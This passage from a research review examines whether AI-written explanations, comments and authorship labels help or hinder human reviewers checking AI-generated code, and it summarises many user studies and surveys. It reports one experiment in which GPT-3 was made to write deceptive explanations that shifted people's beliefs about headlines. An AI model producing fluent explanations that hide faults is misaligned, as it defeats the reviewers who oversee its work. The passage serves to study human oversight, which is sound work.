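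Developers fared worst when they relied on intuition. It played a part in 12 of the 50 responses, and 7 of those were wrong, compared with 4 of the other 38. Overall, 39 responses (78%) were right, which is better than the roughly 61% in the main experiment, although the researchers had picked three of the five functions for their unusually large gaps. Having to justify a verdict aloud may have made people more careful, but these ten developers may also have been better at the task, since the study had no silent group to compare them with.

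### How many errors remain after a review?

Judging by the acceptance rates in the main experiment, such a review gives little protection. Suppose an assistant writes 100 assertions, of which 80 are correct and 20 are wrong. Reviewers who perform like the participants accept 73.9% of the correct ones, or about 59, and 51% of the wrong ones, or about 10. About 15% of the 69 assertions they accept are therefore wrong, compared with 20% if nobody had reviewed them.

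For any share of wrong items q, the share of accepted items that are wrong is

0.510q / (0.510q + 0.739(1 − q)).

Reviewers also reject correct items, and these come to dominate the rejections as the assistant improves:

| Wrong before review | Wrong among accepted items | Correct among rejected items |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 41% | 35% |
| 20% | 15% | 68% |
| 2% | 1.4% | 96% |

If the assistant is good, then nearly every objection from such a reviewer would be mistaken. The code's author could reasonably start to ignore the objections, including the few that were right.

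These figures are illustrative. Half of the assertions in the experiment were wrong, and reviewers who rarely meet an error may accept more of them. A program is also longer than a single assertion and has more places where a fault could be, though its reviewer may have colleagues to ask and days to look. An incorrect assertion interrupts a program that gave the right answer, so somebody may notice it once it runs, whereas a wrong program can keep giving wrong answers without interruption.

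Reviewers did only somewhat better in an earlier experiment by Kabir and colleagues, cited in *How Scientists Use Large Language Models to Program*. Programmers reviewing ChatGPT's answers to Stack Overflow questions missed errors 39% of the time. The paper also reports that most of the scientists who used ChatGPT believed they could usually catch errors in its code and explanations, and suggests that they may have been too optimistic.

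### Reviewing an explanation without the code

Unlike programmers, people who can't read code have only the explanation to check. Many of them now analyse data with assistants that write code behind the scenes. In *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code*, Virk and Liu (2025) examined whether such people could find faults in an analysis from a good description of it.

The researchers recruited ten people who worked in marketing, sales or business development, used marketing data to make decisions, and had no professional experience of programming or data science. Participants reviewed eight analyses of 27 weeks of sales data from a fictional television company. Meta's Llama 3.1 model had written the code for each analysis, then an explanation of its methods and results. The researchers hid the code and corrected the explanations where necessary, so that each described the code accurately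 in terms a layperson could follow.

The researchers also tried to rule out carelessness and excessive trust. A highlighted note beside every task warned that the AI often made mistakes and that some were hard to notice. Participants had to restate the method in their own words before listing its shortcomings, and the three who did best earned a $6 bonus on top of their $8 payment.

The ten participants did not reliably find any of the flaws, and each missed some that could have led to bad business decisions. In one task, the AI was supposed to find the levels of pricing, advertising and other factors that would maximise sales. It considered only levels the company had already tried, so it could never recommend spending more on advertising than the company had spent before. Nobody objected, although seeing the problem requires no knowledge of statistics. Most participants also did not notice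 that an analysis of sudden sales peaks had ignored holidays, which people in marketing know are important.

Participants tended to comment on the general approach and pass over the details. In one explanation, the better of two sales models had a mean squared error (the average squared difference between predicted and actual sales) of about 134 million. A manager can't easily tell from this number whether the predictions are good enough to use. A marketing associate called the comparison of two models productive and saw no obvious deficiencies. A chief marketing officer reviewing the same task complained that no data backed up the results and that "we're just supposed to trust the results".

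People noticed mistakes in what the explanation described more often than they noticed things the AI had left out. This seriously limits any written explanation, because it can accurately describe an analysis that ignores holidays without mentioning holidays.

In a second survey, Virk and Liu tried to make the AI's decisions easier to question. They gave 18 new participants explanations divided into numbered steps, and for half of the tasks they added two alternatives to each decision. The clearest improvement was on a task that asked for the best price between $800 and $1,200. The AI had tested only one price, and eight of nine people who saw the steps noticed, compared with five of ten in the first survey.

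That result is promising but weak. With so few people, Fisher's exact test gives a p-value of about 0.14 for the difference. The researchers also used newly generated analyses in the second survey, so the layout wasn't the only change. The steps alone didn't substantially improve detection of any other flaw. When the explanation of the pricing task also included alternatives, only four of nine people found the flaw, perhaps because the alternatives were technical and drew attention away from a simple mistake. On four other tasks, people who saw alternatives found the most flaws, but most of those flaws were unrelated to the alternatives.

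Every participant received an explanation and every analysis had a flaw, so the surveys can't show whether the explanations helped or whether people could recognise a sound analysis. They do show that a faithful explanation, a warning and a financial incentive aren't enough to make laypeople reliable reviewers. Laypeople would be worse off outside the experiment, where no researcher checks that the explanation matches the code.

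### Comments can increase acceptance

Explanations may change how much code people accept even if they don't help people find errors. Li, Treude and Turel (2025), in *Do Comments and Expertise Still Matter?*, asked 173 programmers to solve a problem in JavaScript, first alone and then with a solution written by ChatGPT. Some of the solutions had comments. The researchers measured how closely each person's final program resembled ChatGPT's, rather than relying on what people said about their own behaviour.

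Programmers used significantly more of the AI's code when it had comments (p = 0.027), and the effect was about the same whatever their expertise. Only seven people left their own code unchanged after seeing the AI's version. However, the researchers asked ChatGPT separately for the versions with and without comments, so the code itself may have differed too.

All of the AI's solutions were correct, so greater acceptance was a good outcome in this experiment. Li and colleagues recommend that assistant makers add comments to encourage people to adopt the code. They leave to later research whether comments would increase the acceptance of faulty code by as much. If programmers respond to the presence of a comment rather than to what it reveals about the code, following the recommendation would also spread bugs.

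*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports an experiment on AI advice outside programming, in which explanations raised the share of appropriate decisions by 2.1 percentage points with one form of advice and 3.8 with another. But it found no significant difference between explanations' effects on following correct and incorrect advice (p = 0.387). The two effects may still have differed, but the overall improvement isn't good evidence that people had become better at telling correct advice from incorrect.

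People's opinion of an explanation is also a poor measure of how much it helps them. In *Beyond the Traceback* (2026), programmers tried to repair faulty Python code using either the standard error message or a version that a language model had rewritten to be clearer. They preferred the rewritten messages in some respects, but those messages didn't reliably help them repair the code. These programmers already knew the code was faulty, which a reviewer normally has to find out.

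### Explanations that argue against the answer

Most explanations present only the case for the AI's answer. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) tested whether it helps to include the case against it. Participants who had finished high school each judged eight AI answers to difficult questions in mathematics, physics and chemistry. Four of the answers were wrong. The participants knew enough to follow an explanation but generally not enough to solve the problem, and they earned a bonus for each correct judgment.

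The study had five groups of about 25 people each. One group saw only the answer, and the other four also saw some kind of explanation. The last column of this table is calculated from other rates that the researchers report.

| Shown with the answer | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 53% |
| An argument for it | 75% | 58% |
| Arguments for and against it | 68% | 47% |
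| The model's full reasoning | 76% | 55% |
| A summary of that reasoning | 65% | 52% |

The researchers conclude that ordinary explanations persuade people without informing them, and that only the two-sided explanation helped people tell right answers from wrong ones. The table supports a weaker conclusion. An argument for the answer made people more likely to accept it when it was wrong, but increased acceptance even more when it was correct. People who saw the model's full reasoning judged correctly 60.4% of the time, the same rate as people who saw both sides.

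Only the group shown the two-sided explanation accepted noticeably fewer wrong answers than the group without an explanation. But each group judged only about 100 wrong answers, so the difference of six percentage points could easily be chance. Even when shown arguments against the answers, people accepted nearly half of the wrong ones. Nobody in this experiment reviewed code, and a programmer may be better able to check an objection to a program than these participants were to check one about chemistry.

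### Explanations that point to the code

A more encouraging result comes from *XSearch* (2026), a tool that searches for existing code to match a written request. It highlights the important words in the request and the corresponding lines of code, so the reader can compare them directly instead of reading a paragraph about each search result.

The researchers gave 20 people 20 requests, each with five candidate programs, only one of them correct. Ten people saw the highlighting and ten saw only the code. Those with the highlighting chose the correct program 80% of the time, compared with 69.5% for the others (p = 0.03), and took 38% less time.

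In one task, the program had to merge two dictionaries (tables of keys and values) and overwrite any key already in the first. One wrong candidate merged them without overwriting existing keys. People without the highlighting often chose a program because it shared words with the request. The highlighting linked words in the request to lines of code, which made it easier to see when a program shared those words but had no line that did the overwriting.

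The paper also reports that the highlighting raised the accuracy of intermediate programmers from 45% to 85%, but this result deserves little weight. The overall averages match the averages for novices, intermediates and experts only if each group had just one intermediate programmer. By the same calculation, the group with highlighting had five experts and the group without had three, so the groups were less evenly matched than the researchers intended.

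The task was also easier than ordinary review in one respect, because participants knew that one of the five programs was right and could compare them to choose the best. A reviewer usually has one program, which may be wrong, and nothing to compare it with. Highlighting can show which line is supposed to carry out a request, but the reviewer still has to work out whether that line does so on every input. For the letter-pair function, the tool might correctly link the words about ties to the comparison `n >= most`, but the reviewer would still have to spot the fault there.

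## Why do explanations of wrong code convince reviewers?

Even an entirely true explanation can leave a reviewer satisfied with a faulty program. Researchers have suggested several reasons, and more than one may affect the same reviewer. Different reasons call for different remedies. If reviewers respond to a confident tone, assistants should write more tentatively. If reviewers stop early because checking is slow, a quicker way to check would help more.

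### The reasons programmers gave

*Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?* (Kabir, Udo-Imeh and colleagues, 2023) found that programmers missed 39% of errors in ChatGPT's answers. The researchers put 517 questions from Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer one another's questions, to the free version of ChatGPT and checked its answers against the accepted human answers, documentation and other sources. They found at least one error in 52% of ChatGPT's answers. ChatGPT ran on GPT-3.5 at the time, so that error rate is no guide to current assistants, but people's reasons for believing wrong answers have probably changed less.

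To study those reasons, the researchers asked 12 people, 11 of them students, to judge pairs of answers. Each pair had one answer from ChatGPT and one from a person, in the same layout. ChatGPT's answer was wrong for five of the eight questions. Participants had 20 minutes and could run code and search the web, but they couldn't use Stack Overflow or ChatGPT. Every participant ran code from at least one answer.

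When the researchers asked participants why they had missed errors, seven of the 12 said that ChatGPT's logical explanations and thorough, readable solutions had made them believe the answer. Six blamed their lack of expertise. The researchers found no significant relationship between knowing a topic and spotting the errors, but a study this small could easily miss one.

Participants preferred ChatGPT's answer 35% of the time, and 77% of those ChatGPT answers were wrong. Overall, five of the eight ChatGPT answers (63%) were wrong, and there were only about 20 such preferences, so the difference could be chance. Participants rated the human answers as more correct on average (4.41 out of 5, against 3.21 for ChatGPT's), so good writing evidently didn't hide every error.

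People's accounts of their own mistakes are also limited evidence. Every participant in the study saw ChatGPT's code with the accompanying text, so it is unclear whether they would have caught more errors without the text.

### The explanation and the code can share a mistake

A model that misreads a request will probably carry the misreading into both the code and the explanation. For example, a user might make Lahiri's request to remove duplicates from a list, wanting to keep one copy of each number. The model might instead write a function that drops every copy of a repeated number, and explain that it keeps the numbers that occur only once. The explanation matches the code, so a reviewer who compares the two will find nothing wrong.

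Kabir and colleagues found that 54% of ChatGPT's wrong answers involved this kind of misunderstanding. In one case, a programmer asked why the file upload area on a web page wasn't showing. ChatGPT treated this as a question about uploading a file and suggested remedies such as changing the file path. The human answer fixed the upload area by adding an identifier to the page's code.

A language model's explanation is also likely to agree with its code, even when the code is wrong. *The Narrative AI Advantage?* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025) points out that a model produces a recommendation and its rationale by the same process of predicting text. The rationale is therefore neither an independent check on the recommendation nor a reliable record of how the model reached it.

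An explanation that misreads the request in the same way as the code can still help a reviewer who knows what the request meant. In this example, such a reviewer can spot the mistake immediately from the words "keeps the numbers that occur only once". The comment on the letter-pair function is harder to deal with because it restates the request correctly, but the code below it doesn't do what was requested.

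Kaufman and Murali's exact comments described the code accurately but brought no significant improvement, which suggests that mistakes shared by the code and its explanation are not the whole problem. A more direct test would compare reviewers who see the assistant's explanation with reviewers who see a description by someone who had read only the code.

### Readers look for agreement

In Kaufman and Murali's think-aloud study, developers usually read the English text before the code. A reader who starts this way already knows what the code is supposed to do, which makes it tempting to look for lines that seem to do it instead of working out what each line does.

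This account fits the kinds of assertion that people judged more accurately. The odds of a correct verdict were about twice as high when an assertion contained an arithmetic equality or a type check, such as a test that an input is an integer. The odds were 0.69 times as high when an assertion contained an implication, which requires one condition to hold whenever another does (p = 0.05). A phrase about integers has an obvious counterpart in the code, whereas an implication requires the reader to consider separate cases. But these comparisons were exploratory, and type checks may simply be easier to understand whichever part people read first.

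*Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2025) suggests that people often can't resist an explanation even when they form an opinion before seeing it, so reading order doesn't seem essential. The experiment used news headlines, not code. Each of 589 participants rated 20 headlines from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true). After each rating, an AI system told them whether the headline was true or false, and they could revise their answer. Some participants saw only this label, while others also saw a reason for it, written by GPT-3, a predecessor of the model behind ChatGPT. The researchers made some of the labels wrong and had GPT-3 write arguments for those too.

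A wrong label alone raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points, and adding an explanation raised it by another 0.32 (p = 0.009). For true headlines, a wrong label alone lowered belief by 1.72 points, and adding an explanation lowered it by another 0.72. Explanations changed the beliefs of people who had already given a rating, but the label alone had more than twice the effect.

Danry and colleagues also report that people changed their ratings more after deceptive explanations than after honest ones. Someone who already leans towards the truth can't change their rating much when the AI agrees, so the larger changes don't necessarily mean that falsehoods are more convincing.

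These results show that an explanation can persuade people who didn't read it first. They can't show how much reading order matters for code, because programmers can inspect and run a function, while the participants had only a headline and their prior knowledge of the subject.

### A true explanation can leave out the fault

Suppose the comment on the letter-pair function read "Counts adjacent letter pairs and returns one that occurs most often." This accurately describes the faulty code, so a reviewer who checks the comment line by line will find support for all of it. The bug is in how the code handles ties, which the comment doesn't mention.

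Some evidence suggests that such omissions are especially misleading. In Kaufman and Murali's study, incomplete comments were the only kind that significantly lowered accuracy, and Virk and Liu's participants had more trouble noticing omissions than mistakes.

Research on persuasion offers a possible reason. *Narrative Persuasion* (Barron and Fries, 2024) reports an experiment, unrelated to programming, on how one person can influence another's interpretation of objective information by proposing a story that explains it. The stories changed people's beliefs, and how well a story fitted the facts was a key factor in how persuasive it was. An incomplete explanation of code can fit everything the reviewer has noticed, so it may be more persuasive than a false one, which may conflict with a line the reviewer can see.

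The headline experiment provides weaker support. Some of GPT-3's deceptive explanations were logical, meaning that the reason they gave would justify the label if the reason were true. Others only appeared to justify it. When the headline was false, participants believed it 0.35 points less after an illogical explanation than after a logical one (p = 0.02), so they seem to have paid some attention to the argument. But when the headline was true and the AI argued that it was false, illogical explanations lowered belief slightly more than logical ones did, though the difference was not significant.

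ChatGPT's answers also seem to have left out warnings. Kabir and colleagues counted different kinds of words in 2,000 pairs of human and ChatGPT answers and found that the human answers used words about risk more often. They take this to mean that people on Stack Overflow warned more about a solution's side effects. A word count doesn't show whether the missing warnings would have revealed any of ChatGPT's errors.

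Kaufman and Murali's results don't show whether omissions in comments mislead reviewers more often than added false conditions do. The result was significant for one kind of comment and not for the other, which doesn't establish that the two differ. If omissions are more misleading, better models may not solve the problem. A model that makes fewer false statements can still omit a case it didn't account for, and reviewers would have less reason to look for that case because the model's explanations are generally accurate.

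### Good writing can pass for competence

Reviewers may also take length, fluency and a confident tone as signs that the writer knows the subject. This is often reasonable when the writer is a person, since someone who doesn't understand a program usually struggles to explain it clearly. But a language model can explain broken code as clearly as working code.

Spinellis extends this argument to the code itself in *Why reviewing AI-generated code is devilishly hard*. Programmers make mistakes for many reasons, such as lapses of attention or a misunderstood specification, and a reviewer may catch them by thinking about the problem differently. A model generates likely continuations of text, so its code tends to look right even when it is faulty. Spinellis draws on psychology research but has no data on reviewers.

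In the 2,000 pairs of answers, ChatGPT used 24% more words that express causes, such as "because", than human programmers did, 10% fewer tentative words, such as "perhaps", and 54% less informal language. Words of certainty, such as "always", were no more common than in human answers, so ChatGPT's answers seemed confident mainly because they contained less hedging and more apparent reasoning. In the separate sample of 517 questions, its answers were also longer, averaging 266 tokens (words or parts of words) against 214 for human answers.

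Some participants in the study liked this style. One said an answer felt "like it's trying to teach me something". But others preferred the casual language of the human answers, and participants rated ChatGPT's answers as less concise. They also recognised which answer was ChatGPT's about 81% of the time, often from its formal language and structure. A polished style could therefore have made some of them more wary.

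The headline experiment gives some reason to doubt that style alone makes explanations convincing. The honest and deceptive explanations didn't differ significantly in length, sentiment, reading level or subjectivity, so those features can't easily explain why their effects differed. Style could still explain why explanations had more effect than bare labels, since GPT-3 wrote all of them in fluent English. A proper test would keep an explanation's claims the same and vary only how confidently they are worded, which neither study did.

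### A plausible text can take the place of a check

Reviewers may also feel that their work is done once they have read a good reason to approve the code. Kaufman and Murali's participants took less time to accept incorrect assertions than to catch them, as we would expect if some had stopped checking early. The best evidence comes from a field experiment outside programming.

Lane and colleagues worked with MIT Solve, which runs competitions for social ventures. Its screeners decide whether each entry is good enough to advance to the next round. In the experiment, 72 experts and 156 community volunteers screened 48 entries to a health equity competition. They worked without AI, with pass-or-fail recommendations from OpenAI's GPT-4, or with the same recommendations plus a written rationale. The researchers randomly assigned each screener to two of the three conditions.

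On subjective criteria, screeners followed the AI's recommendation 12 percentage points more often when it came with a rationale. On objective criteria, which they could check against facts in the entry, the rationale made no significant difference. Experts and volunteers responded similarly.

The results fit better with the idea that people lean on an explanation when they can't easily check the claim than with the idea that good writing is enough to persuade them, since in that case the rationales should have worked on both kinds of criteria. Whether code is correct is an objective question, but for a reviewer with a long change to read and little time, it may be as hard to settle as a subjective one. Kabir and colleagues noticed a similar pattern in programming, where participants often missed errors when checking an answer meant running code or reading long documentation.

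In the screening experiment, people who clicked more on the AI's objective reasons for rejecting an entry overruled it more often, particularly when they had a rationale. Explanations may help people who examine them closely, or these people may have looked closely because they already disagreed with the AI. Similarly, most of the developers who constructed failing inputs in Kaufman and Murali's study were already suspicious.

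Following the AI more often didn't lead to better decisions. In a later paper on the experiment, *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations*, Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025) analysed 3,002 screening decisions and found that adding rationales to the recommendations didn't improve decision quality. They suggest that people used a rationale's coherence as a shortcut for judging whether it was right.

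The researchers have since come to view the rationales more negatively. The 2025 paper reports that screeners made better decisions with AI than without it, whether or not they saw rationales. *AI explanations may do more harm than good* (Wright, 2026), a news article about the latest version of the research, reports that only recommendations without rationales improved decisions. Screeners who saw rationales were especially likely to follow the AI when it recommended rejection, even if an expert panel would have kept the entry. The researchers describe this as "substituting persuasive text for independent verification". The error in code review would be different, because a reviewer persuaded by a wrong explanation would approve a bad program rather than reject a good one.

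Kaufman and Murali's participants were as confident when they were wrong as when they were right. Stopping early can't easily explain this, because someone who knowingly skips a check should feel less sure afterwards. Spinellis points to the illusion of explanatory depth, people's tendency to think they understand how something works much better than they do. Psychologists found it by asking students to explain devices such as sewing machines and can openers. Programmers who change unfamiliar code by hand usually discover gaps in their understanding, because they can't finish the task without understanding the code, but a reviewer can approve a change without noticing them. If this is right, asking reviewers to predict what the code will do on a particular input should lower their confidence when they don't understand it.

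### When checking is worth the effort

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argue in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* that overreliance is a choice rather than an unavoidable bias. In their account, people weigh the effort of checking against what they stand to gain, though not necessarily consciously, and accept the AI's answer when checking doesn't seem worthwhile.

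An invented calculation shows how this could work for a reviewer. Let p be the chance, in the reviewer's opinion, that the code is wrong. Let L be the time a missed bug would cost later, and c the time needed for a check that would certainly find it. Checking is worthwhile if

p × L > c.

Suppose a reviewer thinks there is a 20% chance of a bug that would waste an hour if missed, and a check takes 10 minutes. Checking saves an expected 12 minutes, so the reviewer checks. A fluent explanation might then lower the reviewer's estimate to 10%. The expected saving falls to 6 minutes, and the reviewer approves the code without checking. If the explanation had also cut the check to 2 minutes, checking would still have been worthwhile.

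If well-explained code is usually correct, it makes sense for the reviewer in this example to be less suspicious of it. An explanation becomes a problem when it reduces suspicion more than it should without making the code faster to check.

Vasconcelos and colleagues think that in many earlier experiments, using the AI's explanation to check its answer took about as much effort as doing the task without it. In one, people answered questions about a passage, and reading the explanation took about as much effort as reading the passage. In another, people estimated the calories in a photographed meal, and the explanation was a list of ingredients whose calories they would also have had to estimate. Such explanations give people little reason to check the AI's answer, so it isn't surprising that they didn't reduce overreliance.

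To test the idea, the researchers ran five studies with 731 people, who tried to find the exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI that was sometimes wrong. When the maze was easy, people overrelied on the AI equally whether or not it explained its answer. When the maze was harder, those who saw explanations overrelied less. In two further studies, explanations reduced overreliance more when they were easier to use. People also overrelied less in the fourth study when they could earn more for a correct answer. In the last study, people placed a higher monetary value on explanations when these were easy to understand or the maze was difficult.

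The results on pay suggest that the bias is avoidable, since an unavoidable bias shouldn't shrink when people are paid more for accuracy. But Virk and Liu's bonus didn't turn laypeople into reliable reviewers, perhaps because people who can't recognise a fault gain little from trying harder. In earlier research that Vasconcelos and colleagues discuss, measures that slowed people down, such as a compulsory wait before the AI's explanation appeared, reduced overreliance but also made people reject more of the AI's correct advice.

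A maze is much easier to check than a program. Tracing a route to the exit is enough to confirm that the route works, but a function traced on one input may still fail on others. The maze studies are therefore good evidence that easier checks can reduce overreliance, but not of how large the effect would be for code.

### Explanations that can help

Explanations are most likely to help reviewers when they point to something reviewers can check with less effort than working through the code alone. The highlighting in *XSearch* did this by linking words in a request to lines of code. Kabir and colleagues' participants asked for links to official documentation and a way to run code inside the answer, which would have made ChatGPT's claims quicker to check.

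For the letter-pair function, compare two possible comments:

```python
# Ties are broken alphabetically.
# Example of a tie: top_pair("agagcaca") returns "ag".
```

Both comments are false, but the second is much easier to catch. A reviewer can run the function on the example in a few seconds and see that it returns "ca". To check the first comment, the reviewer has to find the code that handles ties and understand it.

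An example helps only if the code fails on it. An assistant could just as easily have offered "abab", for which the function returns the correct answer, and running it would have given a reviewer one more reason to approve the code. A useful explanation would also list each condition in the request next to the example that tests it, so that a reviewer could see that no example tested the condition about ties.

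## Are reviewers more careful when they know an AI wrote the code?

Code-review tools increasingly show whether an AI helped to write a change. If reviewers check more closely in response, disclosure could help them catch errors that a good explanation hides. Reviewers say they are stricter with AI-written code, but experiments that vary only whether code is labelled as AI-written have found little sign that the label changes their judgements. Many AI-written changes on GitHub also get no visible human review.

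### What reviewers say

Rahman, Alam and colleagues surveyed 239 practitioners from 31 countries for *Plausible Is Not Enough* (October 2026). Of these, 78% had reviewed at least ten AI-written pull requests, and 49% had reviewed more than 40. Respondents answered matched questions about pull requests by human developers and those generated mainly by AI.

| Answer | Human-written | AI-written |
|---|---|---|
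| High or very high initial trust | 52.7% | 15.5% |
| Low or very low initial trust | 6.7% | 40.2% |
| Approves mainly because tests cover the risky behaviour | 41.0% | 23.8% |
| Approves mainly after reasoning through the critical cases | 28.5% | 55.2% |
| If a doubt remains, blocks approval | 19.4% | 43.9% |
| If a doubt remains, asks for specific evidence | 44.7% | 28.7% |
| If a doubt remains, approves and records the doubt | 19.8% | 5.5% |

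The last three rows concern a part of the change that is probably right but that the reviewer can't verify in the time available.

Based on each person's two answers, 64.9% initially trusted AI-written pull requests less than human-written ones, 24.3% trusted both equally and 10.9% trusted the AI-written ones more. Experience as a developer or reviewer didn't predict the size of the difference in trust.

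Respondents reported using about as many ways of checking AI-written code as human-written code (2.9 on average against 3.0), but they chose different ones. For AI-written code, more would run or inspect the tests (65.0% against 52.1%) or rewrite part of the logic themselves (20.5% against 11.1%), and fewer would step through the code in their heads (46.2% against 56.4%). That last difference is a little odd, because reasoning through the critical cases was their most common reason for approving AI-written code.

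Among 158 people who gave reasons why AI-written changes were harder to approve, the most common reason, at 40.5%, was that the AI didn't know the project's context and constraints. Another 29.1% mentioned code that seems right but isn't, and 15.8% mentioned weak or misleading evidence, such as shallow tests and overconfident descriptions. One respondent wrote that they trust only code, not LLM-generated evidence.

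In a second paper from October 2026, *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, Rahman and colleagues examined when reviewers think an AI-written pull request deserves their time. Respondents didn't reject such changes outright, but they wanted a limited scope, a rationale grounded in the project, and someone to answer questions and take responsibility for the code after the merge. They also wanted validation beyond the automated tests that a project runs on each change. Both papers describe 239 practitioners from 31 countries, apparently the same people answering one questionnaire, so the second doesn't independently confirm the first.

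### How far to trust the answers

The two versions of each question appeared on the same page, always with the human version first. Respondents who had just described how they treat a colleague's code may have read the next question as an invitation to explain how AI code differs. The study's description had also announced the comparison, so they could guess what the researchers expected to find. Rahman and colleagues point out that many people gave the same answer to both versions, so the format didn't push everyone towards a contrast. It could still have widened the gaps in the table, and putting the AI version first for half the respondents would have shown by how much.

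Respondents may also have pictured very different pull requests. A reviewer might have imagined a small fix by a trusted colleague for the human version and a sprawling change from a stranger for the AI version. When asked about changes with no clear owner, 29.3% said they would stop reviewing an AI-written one, compared with 14.6% for a human-written one. Their stricter answers about AI-written code may therefore be a reasonable response to the size of a change or the lack of an accountable author, which can also be problems in human-written code.

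People's stated distrust of AI tools doesn't always match their habits either, as Yardim and colleagues' screen recordings of students showed.

Even if the answers are accurate, a stricter reviewer isn't necessarily better at telling correct code from incorrect code. Kaufman and Murali's participants accepted 74% of correct assertions and 51% of incorrect ones. If they became strict enough to accept only 30% of the incorrect assertions, but were no better at telling the two apart (the same d′), they would accept only about 54% of the correct ones.

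### The same code under different labels

*The Effect of Complexity and Provenance on Code Review Decisions* (Singh, Sovrano and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 385 developers. Each developer reviewed a code change and decided whether to accept a proposed revision to it, of the kind that GitHub reviewers can accept with a single click. The researchers presented the revision as the work of either a person or an AI, and used either simple or complex code. They counted acceptance of incorrect revisions separately from rejection of correct ones.

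The label had no statistically supported effect on these decisions. Participants did accept incorrect revisions more often when the code was complex, and the researchers found no evidence that the label changed this.

The experiment could easily have missed a small effect of the label. If equal numbers of people saw each label and each person made one decision, the margin of error on the difference in acceptance rates would be about ten percentage points, and wider for incorrect revisions alone. The experiment would probably have detected an effect as large as the survey's 24.5-point rise in blocking, although refusing to approve a change with an unresolved doubt isn't quite the same decision as rejecting a revision.

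The finding on complexity may matter more in practice. In the survey, 27% of respondents who explained why AI-written changes were harder to approve mentioned their size or number, and another 27% mentioned needless complexity, duplication or poor maintainability. If AI-written changes tend to be more complex, reviewers may accept more of the errors in them whether or not they know an AI wrote the code.

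A larger experiment, *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases Code Review* (Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues, November 2026), also found no effect of disclosing AI use. In it, 447 software engineers at Microsoft each reviewed the same four pieces of code, three of which contained planted bugs. The note accompanying each piece ended by stating whether AI had helped generate the code. The page also showed the author's job title, either Level 1 Engineer (junior) or Principal Engineer (senior). The researchers assigned the AI statement and the job title at random.

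Participants rated the code and its author. Disclosing AI use lowered the author's competence rating by 0.03 standard deviations (95% CI −0.13 to 0.06), so any average penalty was probably small. Job title mattered more. Participants rated senior authors 0.18 standard deviations higher for competence and their code 0.15 higher for effectiveness, although the code was the same.

Participants gave these ratings without deciding whether to approve the code. The number of comments they left is the closest thing to a measure of care, and neither the disclosure nor the job title affected it. Commenting was optional at first, but some people left no comments even on code with planted bugs, so the researchers began requiring at least one.

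The researchers didn't check whether each participant had seen the disclosure, so some may have missed it. When participants added written feedback, they mentioned AI in 28 of 238 reviews where the author had used it and in 7 of 236 where the author hadn't. So at least some people noticed, but these figures don't show how many.

The result may also depend on who the reviewers were, since almost all of them (97.8%) used AI to generate code. Butler and colleagues contrast their result with *Competence Penalty Is a Barrier to the Adoption of New Technology* (Gai, Hou and Tu, 2025), a study of a large Chinese technology company. Reviewers there rated engineers who used AI as 9% less competent, but the penalty came almost entirely from reviewers who hadn't adopted AI. Familiarity with AI could therefore explain why the Microsoft engineers showed no such bias, though the two companies also differ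 in other ways.

The wording of the disclosure may matter too. At Microsoft, the note described AI as assisting a named engineer, who remained responsible for the code. *Biases and Differences in Code Review Using Medical Imaging and Eye-Tracking* (Huang, Leach and colleagues, 2020) labeled some changes as written by a machine alone, and participants accepted those changes less often. The difference was small, and the experiment involved 37 students and predates current AI assistants. But the survey also asked about code generated mainly by AI, so its respondents may have been thinking of something closer to an autonomous machine than the Microsoft engineers were.

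### Looking longer at labelled code

Approvals and ratings don't show how people read the code. Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026), in *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, tracked the eye movements of 32 practitioners from 20 organisations. Each person reviewed four Python files containing planted faults, with up to ten minutes per file. The files averaged 77 lines and came from pre-October 2021 versions of two popular open-source projects, so people had written all the original code.

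The researchers chose seven segments of the files and labelled some of them as the output of CodeForgeAI, a fictional AI tool. They rotated the labels so that each segment was labelled for some participants and unlabelled for others.

Participants looked at labelled code for longer. The extra time was negligible for very short or simple segments but substantial for more complex ones. On one six-line segment, they spent about 5 extra seconds, on top of an average of 15. On a 25-line segment, they spent about 15 extra seconds, an increase of 60%.

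The researchers also measured how far participants' eyes jumped between resting points, since shorter jumps suggest closer reading. The label made no detectable difference to the length of the jumps. Many participants told the interviewers that they had reviewed the labelled code more thoroughly. They did spend longer on it, but this measure gave no evidence that they had read it more closely.

Eye movements are an indirect measure of thoroughness. A reviewer who rereads a difficult condition after reading at the usual pace may well understand it better, even if their average eye jump stays the same. The researchers didn't record whether participants found the planted faults, so we can't tell from the study whether the extra seconds helped.

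Khojah and colleagues attribute the extra time solely to participants' belief that an AI had written the code. But besides naming a tool, the label showed the prompt that had supposedly produced the code, and the editor highlighted the whole labelled segment. Highlighting draws attention, and fourteen participants said they had used the prompt, either as a requirement to check the code against or to help them understand it. A fairer comparison would give human-written code the same highlighting and a similar statement of its purpose.

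In the interviews, 20 of the 32 participants said they had applied the same criteria to all the code. One recalled, "Pretty soon, I just decided that it's all code." The other 12 had changed what they looked for. Those who trusted AI more expected sound logic and concentrated on style and consistency, while those who trusted it less concentrated on the logic. An AI label could therefore lead some reviewers to check the logic more closely and others to check it less closely. If both kinds of reviewer are common, the two effects could partly cancel out in an average.

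Company policies gave participants little help choosing between these approaches. Khojah and colleagues found that such policies often require careful review of AI-generated code without specifying what that involves.

Disclosure had clearer benefits in an older laboratory study by Tang, Chen and colleagues (2024), *Developer Behaviors in Validating and Repairing LLM-Generated Code*. Its 28 student participants checked and repaired code from GitHub Copilot, and the researchers told only some of them that an AI had written it. Those who knew searched more and looked back and forth more often between the code and its comments. Rahman and colleagues add that disclosure improved some aspects of the students' performance.

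However, the study's participants repaired code, which is a different task from deciding whether code needs repair. The study was also small and involved an early assistant. It suggests that disclosure can change how people work, but it is weak evidence that disclosure leads today's professional reviewers to approve fewer incorrect programs.

### What project records show

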